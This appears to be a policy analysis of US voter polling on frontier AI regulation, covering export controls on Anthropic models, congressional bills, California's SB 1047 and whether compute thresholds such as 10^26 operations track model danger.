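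AIPI finished its survey on 11 June. The next day, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026).

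Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic at the end of June, and OpenAI announced a public launch in July after further government testing.

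The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thought this amounted to licensing, and his article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) described GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, made the same charge in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The White House rejected it. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies.

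"De facto approval" would be a more accurate name, since the government dealt with particular models and companies didn't need a permit to operate. Companies were still under real pressure. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that the export controls now serve as an implicit threat to every developer. It also objects that the administration finalised its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework treats companies equally.

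AIPI's polls don't show that voters support officials negotiating releases in private, because none of the questions described that. The 2025 question described a board with a stated task, and the 2026 questions described a formal process. A week after the export controls, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

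### Bills in Congress

House members introduced two quite different AI bills in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act relies on transparency, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act resembles AIPI's 2023 package but does not require a licence. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

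Senate negotiators were discussing a system closer to approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in court. Developers would also have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators, who included the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

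The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so it is another proposal that combines separate policies. In AIPI's January 2026 survey of House districts, 49% of voters wanted states to be able to set their own AI rules even if the federal government also regulated AI, and 37% wanted federal law to override state rules. Support for blocking unsafe models therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for the draft.

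Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that it called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. The framework was a set of principles, not a bill. At that point, no federal law required a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

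## Questions about computing power and limits on model size

### How a threshold works in law

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Lawmakers can therefore impose requirements on a model before it exists, when nobody can test how dangerous it is.

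President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies planning a training run above 10^26 operations to report on the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53, which became law that September, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The law places its heaviest duties on developers of such models that have over $500 million in annual revenue, and it sets no upper limit on computation.

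New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

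### Chips, cloud computing and training runs

AIPI has asked about several policies related to limits on computation, but its toplines from May 2024, July 2024, January 2025 and June 2026 contain no question that specifies a number of operations or proposes a cap on computation.

AI Impacts reports that in July 2023, after reading brief arguments, 56% of voters supported regulating the supply chain for specialised chips and 18% opposed it. Chip rules are one way to enforce a compute threshold, because a government that knows who owns large numbers of advanced chips knows roughly who could train a very large model. But a voter could also support such rules to keep chips away from China.

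The motive for a restriction seems to affect who supports it. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, dated 3 May and evidently from 2024, asked whether to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. Voters were in favour by 61% to 10%, including 76% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) asked Californians about requiring cloud companies to track who builds AI models and assess the risks. The overall result was nearly the same, 59% to 11%, but 70% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour. The samples came from different places, but the wording probably explains much of the reversal, because the first question was about China and the second was about regulating business.

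AIPI came closest to asking about the 10^26 rule in its autumn 2023 poll on Biden's order. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 71% thought testing and monitoring large, powerful training runs was important and should be made stronger, while 10% thought such requirements put undue restrictions on companies. The question had no option for voters who were happy with the order as written. Among all voters, 69% supported the order as a whole and 15% opposed it. Support among Republicans was 64%.

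In December 2023, 75% of voters told AIPI that the government should restrict what private companies can do when training AI models. "What companies can do" could refer to using copyrighted books or personal data just as well as to the amount of training. In an April 2023 Ipsos poll, 66% supported regulating the data that AI can use to train itself. Voters in AIPI's December survey also supported, by 64% to 16%, an emergency power to shut down the riskiest AI research. That power would depend on officials' judgement of the risk, so it wouldn't need a threshold for computing power or model size.

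### A ban on larger systems

AIPI has twice presented voters with a proposal similar to a cap but with no numerical limit. In January 2025 it described a "ban" that would temporarily make it illegal to build AI systems "larger than those currently in existence". Developers could build more powerful systems only after further research had proved them safe. In June 2026 AIPI changed "larger" to "more powerful" and kept the rest of the description almost the same.

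Each time, AIPI asked respondents to choose between the ban and no regulation in one question, and between the ban and safety requirements in another. The first number in each cell is the percentage who chose the ban.

| Group | Ban or no regulation, January 2025 | Ban or no regulation, June 2026 | Ban or safety requirements, January 2025 | Ban or safety requirements, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
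| All | 48–18 | 63–17 | 20–58 | 21–66 |
| Democrats | 47–20 | 73–11 | 16–62 | 26–64 |
| Republicans | 48–18 | 56–24 | 25–55 | 18–69 |
| Independents | 48–16 | 60–17 | 19–56 | 19–66 |

The toplines list no reduced sample for these questions, so the same people presumably answered both. If so, at least 42% of voters in June 2026 chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over safety requirements. That is two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters. In January 2025, the figure was at least 28% of voters, or nearly three-fifths of the ban's apparent supporters.

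These answers are consistent for voters who like safety requirements best, a ban second and no regulation least. If AIPI had offered all three options at once, probably no more than about 21% would have picked the ban, since anyone who ranked it first should also have picked it over safety requirements. The 63% includes everyone who would accept a ban to avoid having no rules. AIPI interprets the result similarly, more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for a ban.

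AIPI found the same pattern with data centres. Support for banning new ones locally fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails. The local ban still did much better than the ban on more powerful AI. It lost 47% to 38%, and Democrats split evenly at 44% each. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, so these results are weak evidence that they want to limit training.

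The 21% may understate support for a conditional ban, because AIPI labelled the option "Ban" and described the competing safety option more attractively. The safety option mentioned bioweapons and AI evading human control, while the ban option mentioned no dangers. In the same survey, 82% of voters, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, agreed that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they can show they can control it, which is also a conditional ban. However, that question included no alternative policy or opposing argument, and "smarter than humans" may have sounded much further off than "more powerful than today's".

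Other polls on halting development also presented a single proposal. In September 2026 Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. AIPI's first survey, in July 2023, found 49% in favour of a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% against. Public First asked about banning new AI research altogether in March 2023, and 24% called it a good idea and 48% a bad one. Support seems to be much higher when a ban is temporary or applies only to the most advanced systems.

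Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart. In January 2025 they gave nearly identical answers when choosing between a ban and no regulation, but by June 2026 they differed by 17 points, well beyond what chance would explain. Democrats also became more willing to choose a ban over safety requirements, perhaps because the Trump administration would now enforce the requirements.

Support for the ban rose from 48% to 63%, but this overstates the shift in its favor, because the share of voters who were unsure fell from 34% to 19%. Among voters who took a side, support rose only from 73% to 79%.

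### Polls on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the only bill with a numerical threshold that AIPI polled on repeatedly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Developers of those models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

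Opponents of the bill had a poll too. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting a survey in which more likely voters opposed SB 1047 than supported it. The polling company Bold Decision found 28% in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral, according to Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The wording explains a lot of the difference from AIPI's results:

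| Poll of Californians, 2024 | What the question said the bill would do | Opponents' case | Supporters' case | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small developers; supporters are fear-mongering | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | 59% | 20% |
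| Bold Decision, August | Create a state agency to decide how AI models can be developed; potentially fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | Companies and jobs leaving California | None | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue | Concentrated power, harm to open-source AI | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | 62% | 25% |

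Bold Decision's question was the most slanted of the three. It gave no reason to support the bill and said the fines would be for failing to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". Just before this question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

The bill's supporters also cited polls in their favour. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor, commissioned a national YouGov poll in September. The question, printed in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), described a requirement for companies to test for risks such as a disrupted financial system, a power grid shutdown or biological weapons, and to add reasonable safeguards. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill, and cited an earlier David Binder Research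 poll in which 77% of Californians were in favour.

The September poll that Colson wrote with Ball is the best guide, since both sides helped word it. It found majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%). That is good evidence that Californians liked the bill's general approach, but it isn't evidence about the threshold, because none of the three questions in the table mentioned the 10^26 operations or the $100 million.

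The omission mattered because the cost threshold was the bill's main answer to the complaint that it would crush small companies. Few startups could spend $100 million training a model. Bold Decision raised the prospect of fines for small startups, and AIPI's July question included opponents' worry about small developers, but neither mentioned the threshold. Support might have been higher in both polls if voters had known about it.

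AIPI's July survey also asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Sixty percent of respondents chose "just right" and 25% chose "not aggressive enough". Respondents probably couldn't judge this without knowing which models the bill covered. AIPI reported that Colson nevertheless called the survey's results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation".

### Does computation track danger?

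Most supporters of SB 1047 defended its threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough proxy, meant to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The argument for using computation is that danger is hard to measure, especially before training, while developers can estimate computation in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute thresholds but accept that laws often use proxies and that nobody has yet devised a better one based on a property of the model.

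Their main objection is that computation is becoming a worse proxy. No research ever found that models above 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and developers have since found other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better at many tasks when it had longer to think, and that computation happens after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

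Computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers have to decide whether the extra computation counts. States could set different rules, and companies would have a reason to keep models just below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as companies, perhaps identifying them by their annual spending on AI research. California's revenue test partly follows this approach.

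A recent disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer strengthens the objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. A 10^26 threshold could therefore cover those two models but miss other highly capable ones.

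David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned on 30 November that a proposed lower threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the threshold about 100 times below the leading frontier models. For most of the Claude models Kaplan described, the gap is less than tenfold, so 10^25 is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. It could still cover smaller companies that are well behind the frontier.

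Kaplan was responding to a different proposal for setting limits, from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

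If algorithms can make models more capable without making them larger, AIPI's two bans are quite different policies. The 2025 version would let a company release a much more capable model that was no larger than existing ones, whereas the 2026 version would forbid it. A cap on computation would work more like the 2025 version. The 71% who wanted stronger monitoring of "large, powerful" training runs may well have assumed that large and powerful go together. A politician who cites them to support a 10^26 threshold is defending a rule that would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.
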